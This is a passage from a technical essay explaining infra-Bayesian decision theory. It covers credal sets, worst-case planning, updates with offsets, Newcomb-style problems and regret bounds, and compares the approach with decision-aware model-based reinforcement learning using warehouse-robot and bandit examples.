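The boundedly rational agent of Oesterheld and colleagues judges a hypothesis by the reward it promises for a single decision. In infra-Bayesianism, each hypothesis also has a promise, but it covers the agent's whole future, and the agent derives it from a partial description of the world. For the warehouse robot, this description might give a successful fetch a probability of 0.8 and leave the ceiling lights unspecified.

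### Hypotheses with gaps

A Bayesian hypothesis has to give a probability to everything the agent observes, including things the agent does not understand. Kosoy explained to Filan, in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, another episode of AXRP, that bad guesses about one part of the world can then spoil what the agent learns about another. Suppose an agent watches a sequence of bits. Each even-numbered bit is 1 with probability 0.8. Half of the odd-numbered bits are 1, in an order too complicated for the agent to learn. The agent has two hypotheses:

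| | Probability that an even bit is 1 | Probability that an odd bit is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis A | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Hypothesis B | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A is exactly right about the even bits, but it predicts the odd ones so badly that each pair of bits typically multiplies the odds in favour of B by about 1.37. After 20 pairs, the odds favour B by more than 500 to 1. The agent ends up predicting the even bits no better than chance, although it started with the right rule for them.

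An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can keep the rule for the even bits and leave the odd bits open. It consists of every probability distribution in which each even bit is 1 with probability 0.8, whatever the earlier bits were. No values of the odd bits can be evidence against it. Such a set is called a credal set if it is closed, meaning it includes its boundary, and convex, meaning it includes every mixture of its members. Convexity makes sense because an agent that cannot rule out two distributions has no reason to rule out a coin toss between them.

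The agent has Knightian uncertainty about which member of the set is correct, meaning that it assigns no probabilities to them. It therefore cannot maximise its expected reward in the usual way. Instead, it chooses the policy π with the best worst case:

maximise over π: min E_P[reward], where the minimum is over all P in H(π).

H(π) is the set of distributions over histories that hypothesis H allows if the agent follows π. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, by Diffractor (Appel's pen name) and Vanessa, describes the minimum over H(π) as the choice of an imaginary adversary called Murphy. If the agent can stake 1 at even odds on any bit, betting that every even-position bit is 1 earns 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 per bet on average, whichever distribution Murphy picks. Bets on odd-position bits could lose every time, so the agent doesn't make them.

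As Kosoy told Filan, any average over the credal set is a single distribution, so an agent that averaged instead would be an ordinary Bayesian whose guarantees again depend on that distribution matching the world.

The gaps also offer a way around irreflexivity, because the agent can leave open the parts of the world that would take too much computation to model, including its own workings.

### Betting against a predictor

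A thought experiment in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* shows how the worst-case rule can protect an agent. Two yes-or-no questions have independent answers, each "yes" with probability 1/2. An opponent picks one question, and the agent may bet on the answer or decline. A correct bet wins 1.1 and a wrong one loses 1. The opponent knows the answers and can predict how the agent would bet on each question.

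A Bayesian agent has one joint distribution over the answers and the opponent's choice of question. It also assumes that its own bet does not affect either. Once it hears the question, it gives one of the two answers a probability p of at least 1/2, so it expects a bet on that answer to earn

1.1p − (1 − p) = 2.1p − 1 ≥ 0.05.

The agent therefore always bets. Suppose it would bet "yes" on both questions. The opponent asks a question to which the answer is "no" whenever there is one:

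| True answers | Probability | Question asked | Agent's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes | 1/4 | Either | +1.1 |
| Yes, no | 1/4 | Second | −1 |
| No, yes | 1/4 | First | −1 |
| No, no | 1/4 | Either | −1 |

The agent's true expected result is 0.25 × 1.1 − 0.75 × 1 = −0.475 per round. Reversing its bets would not help, because the opponent would predict that too. To stop losing, the agent would have to drop the assumption that its bets don't affect which question it faces or the answer.

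An infra-Bayesian agent can keep the probabilities of the answers and leave the opponent's choice open. Its credal set contains every joint distribution in which the four pairs of answers are equally likely, including the one in the table. For every fixed plan that involves betting, some distribution in the set makes the plan lose on average. Declining earns 0 under every distribution in the set, so the agent declines.

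The agent would do even better with a coin that the opponent could not predict. By using it to choose between "yes" and "no", the agent would be right half the time, whatever the opponent asked, and would earn 0.05 per round. Diffractor and Vanessa deliberately don't assume that the agent has such a coin. Their policies are deterministic, and an agent that wants to randomise must choose to use a random number generator in the world, which may be biased or readable by others. This suits an embedded agent, whose random numbers must come from the physical world.

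### A true lower bound

Kosoy uses a bandit problem to compare this kind of hypothesis with the usual alternatives. In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses from a set of options, called arms, and receives the chosen arm's reward. Kosoy's version has an arm for every number x from 0 to 1, and arm x gives the same reward r(x), also between 0 and 1, every time the agent chooses it.

In the realizable version, the agent knows that r is a polynomial of degree d or less, so it can work out the whole function from d + 1 arms. If d is 1, r is a straight line, so two pulls are enough. An agent that gets 0.3 from arm 0 and 0.6 from arm 1 knows that r(x) = 0.3 + 0.3x and that arm 1 is best.

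In the agnostic version, r can be any function, and the agent still has to find the best arm. No algorithm can guarantee this, because even after a million pulls the agent knows nothing about the infinitely many arms it has not tried.

The third version keeps the unrestricted reward function but asks for less. Each hypothesis is a polynomial f of degree d or less, with values between 0 and 1, and it is true if

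r(x) ≥ f(x) for every arm x.

The hypothesis leaves open how far the rewards exceed f. It guarantees the maximum value of f, because the agent can earn at least that much by pulling the arm where f is highest. The agent's task is to earn at least as much as any true hypothesis guarantees.

Kosoy proposes an optimistic search. At every step, the agent takes the lower bounds that are still consistent with the rewards it has seen, picks the one with the highest peak, and pulls the arm at that peak. Suppose d is 1, arm 0 gives a reward of 0.3, arm 1 gives 0.6 and arm 0.37 gives 0.95. The other arms give erratic rewards that never fall below 0.2 + 0.3x. Several lines tie at the start, and the agent happens to begin with f(x) = x.

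| Pull | Most optimistic line | Its peak | Arm pulled | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 1 − 0.4x | 1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.3 + 0.3x | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |

From the third pull on, the agent stays with arm 1. A straight line has its highest value at one end of the range, and a true lower bound cannot exceed the reward at either end, so no true hypothesis guarantees more than 0.6. The true line 0.2 + 0.3x guarantees only 0.5. The line in the last row may be false for some arms the agent never tried, but this does no harm. The agent never discovers that arm 0.37 gives a reward of 0.95, which no true hypothesis in its class could have guaranteed.

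Higher-degree polynomials can peak between the ends, and the search can take longer. Kosoy expected the search to converge quickly for low degrees but had not derived a rate.

### What exactly is guaranteed?

Quasi-realizability is the assumption that the hypothesis class contains a true but incomplete description of the world. Taken literally, this is very easy to satisfy, because the lower bound f(x) = 0 is always true in the bandit problem, just as "anything can happen" is true of every world. But neither guarantees the agent any reward, so an embedded agent needs a true hypothesis that is informative enough to guarantee a useful one.

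To state the guarantee for reinforcement learning, let U be the discounted sum of rewards, scaled to lie between 0 and 1 for every γ. The promise of a hypothesis H is its best worst-case value:

V(H) = max over π of min E_P[U], with P in H(π).

The regret of a policy under H is V(H) minus the policy's own worst-case value. A class of hypotheses is learnable if there is a family of policies, one for each γ, whose regret under every hypothesis in the class goes to zero as γ approaches 1. A higher γ makes the agent more patient, so the time it spends learning matters less. If each hypothesis allows only one distribution per policy, these definitions reduce to the classical ones in *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism*.

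Now suppose that H is true, which means that the real distribution over histories belongs to H(π) whatever policy π the agent follows. The real distribution cannot be worse than the worst member of the set, so

(real value of π) ≥ (worst-case value of π under H) = V(H) − (regret of π under H).

The agent earns at least V(H), minus an error that vanishes as the regret goes to zero. If several hypotheses in the class are true, this bound holds for each of them, including the one with the highest V(H).

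The agent can have a prior over its hypotheses even though it has none over the members of each credal set. It chooses the policy with the highest prior-weighted average of worst-case values. If a countable class of hypotheses is learnable and each has a nonzero prior probability, the agent's regret under each hypothesis goes to zero. The nonzero prior requirement resembles the grain of truth that Bayesian agents need, but here it applies to a hypothesis that only partly specifies the world.

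Learnability rules out some hypothesis classes. In the earlier example, an agent has to choose between two doors, one of which hides a trap. A class with one hypothesis for each door being safe is not learnable, because the first choice may be irreversible. The designer could replace the two hypotheses with a single one that leaves open which door is safe. That class is learnable, but only because the payoff it guarantees is zero. Murphy can put the trap behind whichever door the agent plans to take.

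### How the agent updates

An agent with a credal set cannot simply apply Bayes' rule to each member, because the result may contradict its own earlier plan. Diffractor and Vanessa illustrate this with an agent that sees the result of a fair coin toss and then has to say "heads" or "tails". It has Knightian uncertainty between two environments:

| | Coin lands tails | Coin lands heads |
|---|---|---|
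| COPY | 1 for "tails", 0 for "heads" | 0 for "tails", 1 for "heads" |
| REVERSE HEADS | 0.5 for either | 1 for "tails", 0 for "heads" |

Before the toss, the best deterministic plan is to say "tails" whatever happens. This earns 0.5 on average in COPY and 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS, so its worst case is 0.5. Saying what the coin shows earns 1 in COPY but only 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS.

Suppose the coin lands heads and the agent now considers only the rewards still available. Each answer earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, so both have a worst case of 0, and the agent no longer has a reason to follow its plan.

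The infra-Bayesian update prevents this by keeping more information. It replaces each probability distribution with what Aryal and colleagues call an affine measure, or a-measure. This consists of a probability measure μ, a scale λ and an offset b, and it gives a plan with reward function f the value

λ E_μ[f] + b.

At first, both environments have a scale of 1 and an offset of 0. When the agent makes an observation, it updates each environment in three steps:

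1. It removes from the measure all histories that contradict the observation.
2. It multiplies the scale by the probability that the measure gave to the observation.
3. It adds to the offset the expected reward from the histories it removed, weighted by their probability and the old scale.

Heads had a probability of 0.5 in both environments, so both scales become 0.5. If the coin had landed tails, the agent would have said "tails" and earned 1 in COPY and 0.5 in REVERSE HEADS. The offsets are therefore 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

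| | Scale | Offset | Value of saying "heads" | Value of saying "tails" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPY | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 |
| REVERSE HEADS | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 × 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 = 0.75 |
| Worst case | | | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The agent says "tails", as it had planned. A final step rescales the values so that a reward of 0 everywhere is worth 0 and a reward of 1 everywhere is worth 1. Before rescaling, these two have worst-case values of 0.25 and 0.75, so the agent subtracts 0.25 from every value and divides by 0.5. This leaves "heads" worth 0 and "tails" worth 0.5, without changing their ranking.

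A Bayesian agent can ignore the branch that did not happen because it has only one distribution. The offset from that branch adds the same amount to every option, so it cannot change which is best, and the update reduces to Bayes' rule. With several distributions, the offsets can differ and so affect which environment is the worst case for each option. In the example, COPY already has 0.5 from the tails branch, which can make up for a bad result after heads.

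The third step uses the reward function, so what the agent believes after an observation depends partly on what it wants. Suppose REVERSE HEADS gave a reward of 1 after tails instead of 0.5. Both offsets would be 0.5, and the two answers would tie after heads, even though the coin and the observation were the same. The offset also depends on what the agent would have done in the other branch. With the original reward of 0.5, if the agent had planned to say "heads" after tails, the offsets would be 0 and 0.25, and "heads" would be the better answer.

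An infra-Bayesian agent's updated beliefs therefore depend on its goal, much as a decision-aware model does. If the owner changed the goal, the agent would need its original hypotheses and its record of observations to calculate the new offsets.

Kosoy acknowledged to Filan that Gilboa and Schmeidler had already described an equivalent update rule in different mathematical terms. Kosoy and Appel combine the rule with regret bounds and other parts of reinforcement learning, and apply it to worlds that predict the agent.

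### Worlds that respond to the policy

The worst-case rule alone would fail in Newcomb's problem. If the agent leaves the prediction open, one-boxing earns 10 or 0 and two-boxing earns 11 or 1, which gives two-boxing the better worst case. The hypothesis must also include the condition that the prediction is correct.

Diffractor and Vanessa do this with what they call the Nirvana trick. The credal set contains one environment for each policy that the predictor might expect. The agent receives an infinite reward if it ever acts differently from the prediction. Murphy chooses the environment that is worst for the agent, so it never chooses one with a false prediction.

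| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent one-boxes | 10 | ∞ | 10 |
| Agent two-boxes | ∞ | 1 | 1 |

The agent now one-boxes. Each environment in the set responds only to actions, but Murphy's choice among them depends on the agent's policy, so the set as a whole behaves like a policy-dependent world. The trick with infinite rewards needs deterministic policies, because a randomising agent would sometimes contradict any prediction of a definite action. In Death in Damascus, the traveller's action would therefore be to choose the odds on a random number generator, and Death would predict those odds.

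*Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* replaces the infinite reward with missing probability. It lets the probabilities in a hypothesis add up to less than 1 and treats the missing part as the probability of a contradiction. The agent minimises its worst-case expected loss, and a contradiction contributes no loss, so Murphy again has no reason to choose a false prediction. If an agent has this model of Newcomb's problem among its hypotheses and faces the problem repeatedly, it must converge to one-boxing to achieve low regret. The value-based learners of Bell and colleagues, by contrast, drifted towards two-boxing.

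The same method gives the best policy in counterfactual mugging, largely because of the offset. A predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $10,000, but only if it expects that the agent would have paid after heads. A policy of paying earns 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950 on average, and a policy of refusing earns nothing. After heads, an agent that ignored the tails branch would see only a loss of $100. The infra-Bayesian agent pays because its offset still includes the $5,000 that a prediction of paying was worth in the tails branch.

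The method fails if a false prediction can prevent the agent from ever proving it false. Suppose both boxes in Newcomb's problem are transparent, and the predictor puts 10 in the second box only if it expects the agent to take that box alone on seeing it full. The best policy is to do that. But Murphy can choose the environment in which the predictor expects two-boxing. The second box is then empty, so the agent never faces a full box and its actions can't contradict the prediction. The agent learns to expect an empty box under every policy, takes both boxes for a reward of 1, and sees no advantage in one-boxing if the box were full.

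A condition called pseudocausality rules out such cases. Roughly, it requires any suboptimal policy to differ from the best one in some situation that can arise under the suboptimal policy. In the transparent problem, a committed two-boxer never sees a full box, which is the only situation where its policy differs from the best one.

Adding a little noise fixes this. Suppose the predictor accidentally fills the box 1% of the time even when it expects two-boxing. The agent then occasionally gets a chance to contradict the prediction. The probability that a false prediction goes uncontradicted for 100 rounds is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and for 500 rounds it is below 1%. With enough rounds, the agent's best policy in the model is again the best policy in the real problem.

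### The agent's own computation

An infra-Bayesian agent can also leave open the result of a calculation it has not finished. In the bet on a remote digit of π, it can allow both values of the digit. If that were its only hypothesis about the digit, the bet's worst case would be 0, and the agent would prefer any guaranteed reward, however small. To value the bet near 1/2, it would also need a hypothesis about how often such digits are 1. Kosoy's "Turing reinforcement learning" gives the agent a computer to run programs on, so it can learn about computations by experiment.

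This still keeps the agent separate from its world, and its hypotheses still describe what it will observe. To become such a hypothesis, a physical theory needs additional rules, called bridge rules, that translate particles or fields into camera pixels. Kosoy gave Filan an example of the problem this causes, in which someone throws a towel over an agent's camera and every pixel turns black. For an agent whose hypotheses describe pixels, "the laws of physics change whenever all pixels are black" is only slightly more complicated than "the laws of physics stay the same". A physicist, who sees nothing special about one camera, would find the first hypothesis absurd.

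Kosoy and Appel developed infra-Bayesian physicalism to remove this separation. It describes the world from the outside. Each hypothesis is a joint belief about the state of the physical universe and the outputs of all programs, and the two are linked. For example, if a computer in the universe runs a program and displays the result, the number on its screen must match the program's output.

The agent uses these links to locate itself. It knows its own source code, which it treats as a program that takes a history of observations and actions and returns the next action. To check whether a hypothesis predicts that the agent will see a red room, the agent supposes first that its program would respond to a red room by raising the left hand, and then that it would raise the right. If the physical universe would look different in the two cases, the program must be running somewhere with "red room"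 as its input, so the hypothesis predicts that observation. If the universe would look the same, the agent has no reason to expect a red room. Partial overlap between the two cases gives a probability in between. Kosoy and Appel call the general form of this calculation the bridge transform.

The agent never has to simulate itself to the end, because it leaves the output of its own program open. It considers what would follow from each possible policy and chooses the one with the lowest worst-case loss. However, someone could run its program with a false history. Kosoy therefore makes the agent responsible only for choices that follow an unbroken history, in which the universe ran its program at every earlier step and the recorded actions are those it would have taken. Without this restriction, the agent could not trust its memory enough to learn from it.

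The agent's goals also have to be defined by a loss that depends on which programs are running and what they output, so the agent cannot distinguish a physical object from an exact simulation of one. A further restriction, the monotonicity principle, is that the agent can never prefer that a program not run. Kosoy described this as the most controversial part of the theory. The agent can never be certain that a program isn't running, because a more detailed description of the universe might reveal it. If the agent wanted a program not to run, the worst case would therefore always be that the program is running, whatever the agent did.

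Kosoy and Appel's original article on physicalism proves no bounds on the agent's loss. Kosoy told Filan that the ideas should at least give simple bounds. Under such a bound, an agent that can find out, with almost no loss, which kind of universe it is in or what a certain program outputs should do about as well as if it had known from the start.

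## Is infra-Bayesianism better placed than decision-aware modelling?

An incomplete hypothesis can be true when no complete one is, but this helps an agent only if it can find its true hypotheses without losing too much reward while it learns. Kosoy and Appel have proved upper bounds on that loss in settings simpler than infra-Bayesian physicalism.

### Regret bounds for incomplete hypotheses

In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kosoy (2024) studies bandit problems in which each hypothesis gives every arm a credal set of outcome distributions. In every round, nature can pick any distribution from the chosen arm's set, and its pick may depend on everything that has happened so far.

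One of the examples is a city that sets the timing of its traffic lights each day. The residents of one neighbourhood make a fixed expected number of trips to the beach and the cinema combined, but the split between the two may depend on the weather, the films or the lights themselves. A hypothesis consists of two numbers, this total and the expected traffic on another road, and leaves the split open. The city looks for the timing that minimizes waiting times under the worst possible split.

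Kosoy's algorithm keeps a set of hypotheses that fit the data, picks the one with the highest promise, and pulls its best arm until the results narrow the set. Over N rounds, the agent's regret relative to the promise of a true hypothesis is at most on the order of

(R/S) × D_Z² × D_W^(5/6) × √N,

ignoring logarithmic factors and a term that does not grow with N. D_Z is the number of dimensions in which the hypotheses vary, and D_W is the number of linear conditions that each one places on the expected outcome. R and S depend on the geometry of the problem. S is small, for example, if a credal set meets the edge of the possible distributions at a shallow angle. The average regret per round shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. If a suitable gap separates the hypotheses, the total grows only with the logarithm of N.

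The theorem requires each credal set to consist of all distributions whose expected outcome satisfies certain linear equations. This excludes inequalities, such as the lower bounds on reward in Kosoy's polynomial bandit. The restriction is hard to drop, because Kosoy constructs hypotheses arbitrarily close to simple inequalities, with arms in D dimensions, for which any algorithm's regret over N rounds can grow as fast as N^((D−3)/(D−1)). For D = 21 this is N^0.9. Ignoring constants, the average regret per round would then fall to only about a quarter of its initial value after a million rounds, compared with a thousandth under a √N bound.

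Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, extend the theory to reinforcement learning in episodes. Their models are robust Markov decision processes, which give a set of distributions over the next state and reward for each state and action. If no model promises more than 1 per episode, the regret over T episodes of H steps is at most on the order of

H√(S³AT),

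where S is now the number of states and A the number of actions. Ignoring constants and logarithms, with H = 10 and A = 2, an agent whose models have two states needs about 160,000 episodes to bring its average regret down to 0.1. With the 2,048 states of the full warehouse, it needs about 1.7 × 10¹⁴. Leaving the irrelevant lights out of the state is therefore as valuable here as it is in decision-aware modelling.

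For a finite class of hypotheses, the agent learns from a kind of prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor that bets against the agent's forecasts when they fall outside the hypothesis's credal sets. Another bettor, a pessimistic one, profits if the agent overestimates its rewards. The agent sets its forecasts so that the bettors' total wealth cannot grow. If the forecasts kept contradicting a true hypothesis, its bettor would keep winning, so the forecasts must come to agree with that hypothesis. The total error grows only with the logarithm of the number of hypotheses, much as it does for a Bayesian agent with a true hypothesis.

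These bounds assume that each episode starts from the same state, which an embedded agent cannot arrange exactly. But they allow nature to behave differently in every episode, including in ways that depend on past episodes and on the agent's policy for the current one. Warehouse staff can therefore remember what the robot did yesterday, as long as their reactions stay within the sets that a true model allows. This assumption is weaker than a perfect reset, although a robot that breaks permanently may still violate it.

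### A six-state model of the lights

An incomplete model can be much smaller than an exact value-equivalent one. In one example, ten lights counted upwards in binary, and fetching a parcel required an even number of them to be on. An exact model had to include all ten lights.

A robust model can use the simpler fact that the number of lights on is never odd three times in a row, because every second step of the count changes only the last light. The model needs to record only whether the robot holds a parcel and how many steps in a row the number has been odd (0, 1 or 2), which gives six states. After two odd steps, the next number must be even. Otherwise, Murphy chooses whether it is odd or even.

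With γ = 0.9 and a penalty of 0.1 per attempt, the best worst-case policy is to fetch whenever the robot's hands are empty and deliver whenever it has a parcel. If the robot starts with empty hands and an even number of lights on, this policy guarantees about 0.95. An even simpler hypothesis, that each attempt succeeds with some probability between 0 and 0.8, is also true, but it provides no useful guarantee because Murphy can make every attempt fail.

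An ordinary model with a success probability of 0.4 would lead the robot to the same actions, but the six-state model is true, so its guarantee holds. The error bound for approximate value equivalence, by contrast, was too loose to protect the robot. Someone still has to think of the rule about odd steps or put it in the hypothesis class.

### What low regret allows

In *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, Matolcsi argues that infra-Bayesian guarantees are still weak, because an agent can meet them and behave foolishly whenever the world is more favourable than the worst case its hypotheses allow.

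Suppose the agent loses 3 from each bad observation and 1 each time it touches a hot stove, and that touching the stove has no other effect. The agent touches the stove every round as long as bad observations arrive in exactly the rounds whose number is square-free (not divisible by 4, 9, 16 or any other square above 1). After the first exception, it never touches the stove again. About 60.8% of numbers are square-free, so if the world follows this pattern, the agent loses an average of about 0.608 × 3 + 1 = 2.82 per round. It would lose 1 less per round if it never touched the stove.

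If the agent's only hypothesis is that anything can happen, its regret is still negligible. Murphy does the most damage by sending a bad observation in every round, which causes a loss of 3 and soon breaks the pattern. No policy has a better worst case, so the habit of touching the stove adds little to the agent's regret.

If we now add a hypothesis that the observation is always good in rounds divisible by 4 or 9, Murphy can send bad observations in at most two thirds of the rounds, so an agent that avoids the stove loses at most 2 per round. Murphy can make the foolish agent lose 2.82 per round by following the square-free pattern. The foolish agent's regret under this hypothesis is therefore 0.82 per round, so a policy with low regret cannot have the habit. The hypothesis rules out the mistake even though it describes only part of the pattern. A classical learner whose hypotheses are all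 finite-state models lacks this protection.

The agent therefore needs hypotheses that account for most of the good things that happen to it. Matolcsi considers rules that limit the average loss from everything the agent does not model, but an average needs a time frame. A world with ever longer runs of good and bad observations, like the coin with doubling runs, would violate every rule that uses a fixed time frame. A rule about the average over the agent's whole life would have to depend on the discount factor, and that dependence makes learning impossible in general. For example, to test the claim that a stove turns things to gold after burning the agent for half its life, the agent would have to spend half its life being burned.

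A commenter on the essay accepted that low regret does not rule out touching the stove, but argued that a natural algorithm would touch it only if doing so was optimal under some plausible hypothesis. They proposed a stronger requirement, that the agent converge to a policy that stays optimal when a little noise is added to the true hypothesis. They then withdrew it because two hypotheses can both be true, one more detailed than the other, and there may be no single policy that is optimal for both. They tentatively concluded that an agent with a rich prior may have to keep testing the stove. Matolcsi objects that a change in the weather should not undo what the agent has already learned.

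Classical learners may also do better outside their hypothesis class than simple examples suggest. Matolcsi cites a 2011 result by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane about Solomonoff induction, which gives simpler computable sequences a higher prior probability. If every even-numbered bit is 1, Solomonoff induction learns to predict those bits even when the odd ones follow no computable rule. According to Matolcsi, the case where the even bits are random with a fixed probability is open. An embedded agent could not run Solomonoff induction, because it is uncomputable, but the result shows that a Bayesian can still make some good predictions when the true hypothesis is missing.

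### The trapped arm

The experiments of Aryal and colleagues show the advantages and disadvantages of worst-case reasoning. In their main learning test, an agent chooses between two arms that give a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7, without knowing which is which. In a risky world, the 0.7 arm also occasionally gives a reward of −1,000, which never happens in a safe world. The Bayesian agents assign a probability to the world being risky, while the infra-Bayesian agent has Knightian uncertainty about it.

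| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Bayesian's prior probability of risk | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | – | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | – | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

With a badly wrong prior, the Bayesian agent had more than 60 times the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret, but with the right prior the two did equally well. In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution led to high regret. Each pull of the worse arm there adds 0.4 to regret on average, so a regret of 39.6 is equivalent to 99 such pulls.

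This experiment tests priors, not non-realizability, because the true world was always among the possibilities that both kinds of agent considered. Even the misled Bayesian gave risky worlds a probability of 1%. To test non-realizability, the researchers would have to put the agents in a world that none of their complete models describes, such as one where the trap moves by a rule those models leave out. The Newcomb experiment doesn't test it either, because the agent had nothing to learn.

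In another test, the arms' success probabilities could change at every step, between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second arm, which guarantees a success probability of at least 0.4, and it would not switch no matter how often the first arm did better. A Bayesian with a uniform prior over the ranges would make the same choice. The classical agents that did worse had priors concentrated on a single corner of the allowed region.

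Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that their agent's regret remains linear, so it can keep losing a fixed amount per round. The √N bounds measure regret against a different benchmark, so the two results are consistent. In a safe world, the agent that always pulls the worse arm earns 0.3 per round, which is all that its single hypothesis "safe or risky" guarantees. Its regret is zero by Kosoy's measure but 0.4 per round compared with the best arm.

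A designer could instead make "the world is safe" a separate hypothesis. By Appel and Kosoy's definition, an agent with low regret on every hypothesis must then approach 0.7 per round in a safe world. But the agent has to risk the trap to find out whether the world is safe. The bounds also assume rewards between 0 and 1, so a possible loss of 1,000 makes them about a thousand times looser.

### Comparing the two approaches

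| | Decision-aware models | Infra-Bayesianism |
|---|---|---|
| What the hypothesis class must contain | A model with the right values for the chosen policies | A true hypothesis, possibly incomplete, with a useful promise |
| What the agent can expect | The best policy's reward, if the values are right for every deterministic policy | The highest promise of any true hypothesis, minus regret |
| Role of the reward | Determines which models are good enough | Determines each promise and enters the update |
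| Role of the policy class | Determines which values must be right | Determines which policies the agent can compare by their worst case |
| World that responds to the policy | The standard models need the policy as an extra input | A hypothesis can give each policy its own credal set |
| Computation | Feasible with neural networks | No efficient algorithm for the main bounds |
| Largest results | Go, chess, shogi and Atari games | Small problems without changing states |

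Both approaches need something true in the hypothesis class. Infra-Bayesianism works better when the agent understands only part of its world, because approximate value equivalence has to account for the rest with an error bound that holds in every state. Appel and Kosoy criticise such guarantees in general, because realistic approximations tend to work in some regions and fail in others.

The infra-Bayesian guarantee is weaker in another respect. If a hypothesis is true, the agent is assured only of the minimum reward that hypothesis implies, which may be far below what the best policy would earn.

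An infra-Bayesian agent that leaves something open can also fail when its goal changes. When the warehouse owner began to charge for a light that came on whenever the robot fetched, a robot with a value-equivalent model kept working when it should have stopped. Suppose an infra-Bayesian robot has the right rule for parcels but leaves the light's behaviour open. In the worst case, the light is on at every step after the first, whatever the robot does, for a total charge of 9. Working is then worth 4.19 − 9 = −4.81 and stopping −9, so this robot also wrongly keeps working, although it does not overestimate its reward as the other robot does. To avoid the mistake, it needs a hypothesis that links the light to its own actions, and the old goal gave it no reason to look for one.

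Infra-Bayesianism has a clearer advantage in worlds that respond to the agent. Appel and Kosoy's bounds hold even when the environment adapts to the agent's past behaviour, whereas most of the theory of decision-aware models assumes that the world's rules stay fixed.

The practical evidence favours decision-aware modelling. MuZero plays board games at a superhuman level, while Aryal and colleagues' infra-Bayesian agent handles problems with a few possible outcomes and no states. Kosoy's analysis does not consider how much computation is needed, and Appel and Kosoy list finding a polynomial-time algorithm with a comparable bound as an open problem. This is a serious gap because an embedded agent has limited computing power by definition. However, MuZero's success does not come from the optimality theorem, which requires correct values for policies that MuZero's model often values incorrectly.

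### Can the approaches be combined?

Robust reinforcement learning already combines learned models with worst-case evaluation. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2025) defines a policy's value as its lowest expected reward across a given set of transition rules, and this value satisfies a version of the Bellman equation. *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* (2019) uses the same idea to train neural networks. When the network learns the value of an action, its training target uses the lowest expected value of the next state across the set of models.

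These methods are only a partial precedent. Appel and Kosoy point out that most of this work assumes the set is a ball around a central model, and that the agent trains in the world this model describes. The central model is usually a simulator, so the designer needs a simulator close to reality, and the agent's hypothesis class must contain the simulator.

Farahmand's original value-aware loss also takes a worst case, but over value functions instead of worlds. *Equivalence Between Wasserstein and Value-Aware Loss for Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Cater and colleagues, 2018) connects this loss to the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into another. As *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the worst-case error equals this distance if the class of value functions contains every function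 that changes by at most 1 per unit of distance between states.

This suggests a way to turn a decision-aware model into a credal set. Suppose a model predicts a distribution over where a parcel will land, and this distribution is within a Wasserstein distance of 0.1 metres of the true one. If the parcel's value changes by at most 2 per metre, the predicted expected value is wrong by at most 0.2. The agent can take all distributions within 0.1 metres of the prediction as its credal set and plan for the worst of them. It can rely on the set containing the true distribution only if someone knows that 0.1 metres is large enough. The distance must also ignore irrelevant differences, such as changes in the ceiling lights, or the set will be needlessly large.

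Appel and Kosoy's own proof contains a closer link. To handle all robust models at once, they replace each one with a simpler surrogate. The surrogate recommends one action in each state s and requires only that, for this action,

E[ r + V(s′) ] ≥ V(s),

where r is the reward, s′ is the next state, and V gives the original model's worst-case value under its best policy. The surrogate leaves the results of all other actions open. It is true whenever the original model is true, and it makes the same promise. For the full warehouse, it consists of 2,048 values and 2,048 recommended actions per time step, compared with 8,384,512 free transition probabilities in an exact model.

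Appel and Kosoy do not discuss value equivalence, but the surrogate is in effect a one-sided version of it. It replaces the equality between two Bellman operators with an inequality that must hold for only one policy. This is enough to guarantee that the recommended policy actually earns at least V(s) from every state, by backward induction from the end of the episode, where no reward remains. A decision-aware model could therefore be wrong about nearly everything and still support a guarantee, provided it never overestimates the value of the policy it recommends.

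Another way to combine the two approaches could be to keep every model that gives the right values for the policies tried so far, and to judge each new policy by the lowest value any of these models gives it. This would correct some of the errors that planners exploit. In Aguilar Martín's cart experiment, the data contained no collision, so the agent would keep both a model with a wall in front of the large reward and one without. If the data showed that it could reach the small reward on the left, the agent would go there instead of driving into the wall.

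But the same caution would preserve the error about the two docks. The model in which a parcel is lost on the way to the far dock would stay in the set, so the one untried policy would be worth 0 in the worst case, and the robot would never discover that this policy earns 9. Kosoy's algorithm avoids this by being pessimistic within each hypothesis and optimistic across them. If the class included the hypothesis that the far dock guarantees 9, the robot would test it. The test does little harm if a lost parcel wastes one episode, but the robot may not survive it if the hypothesis is wrong about an open stairwell.
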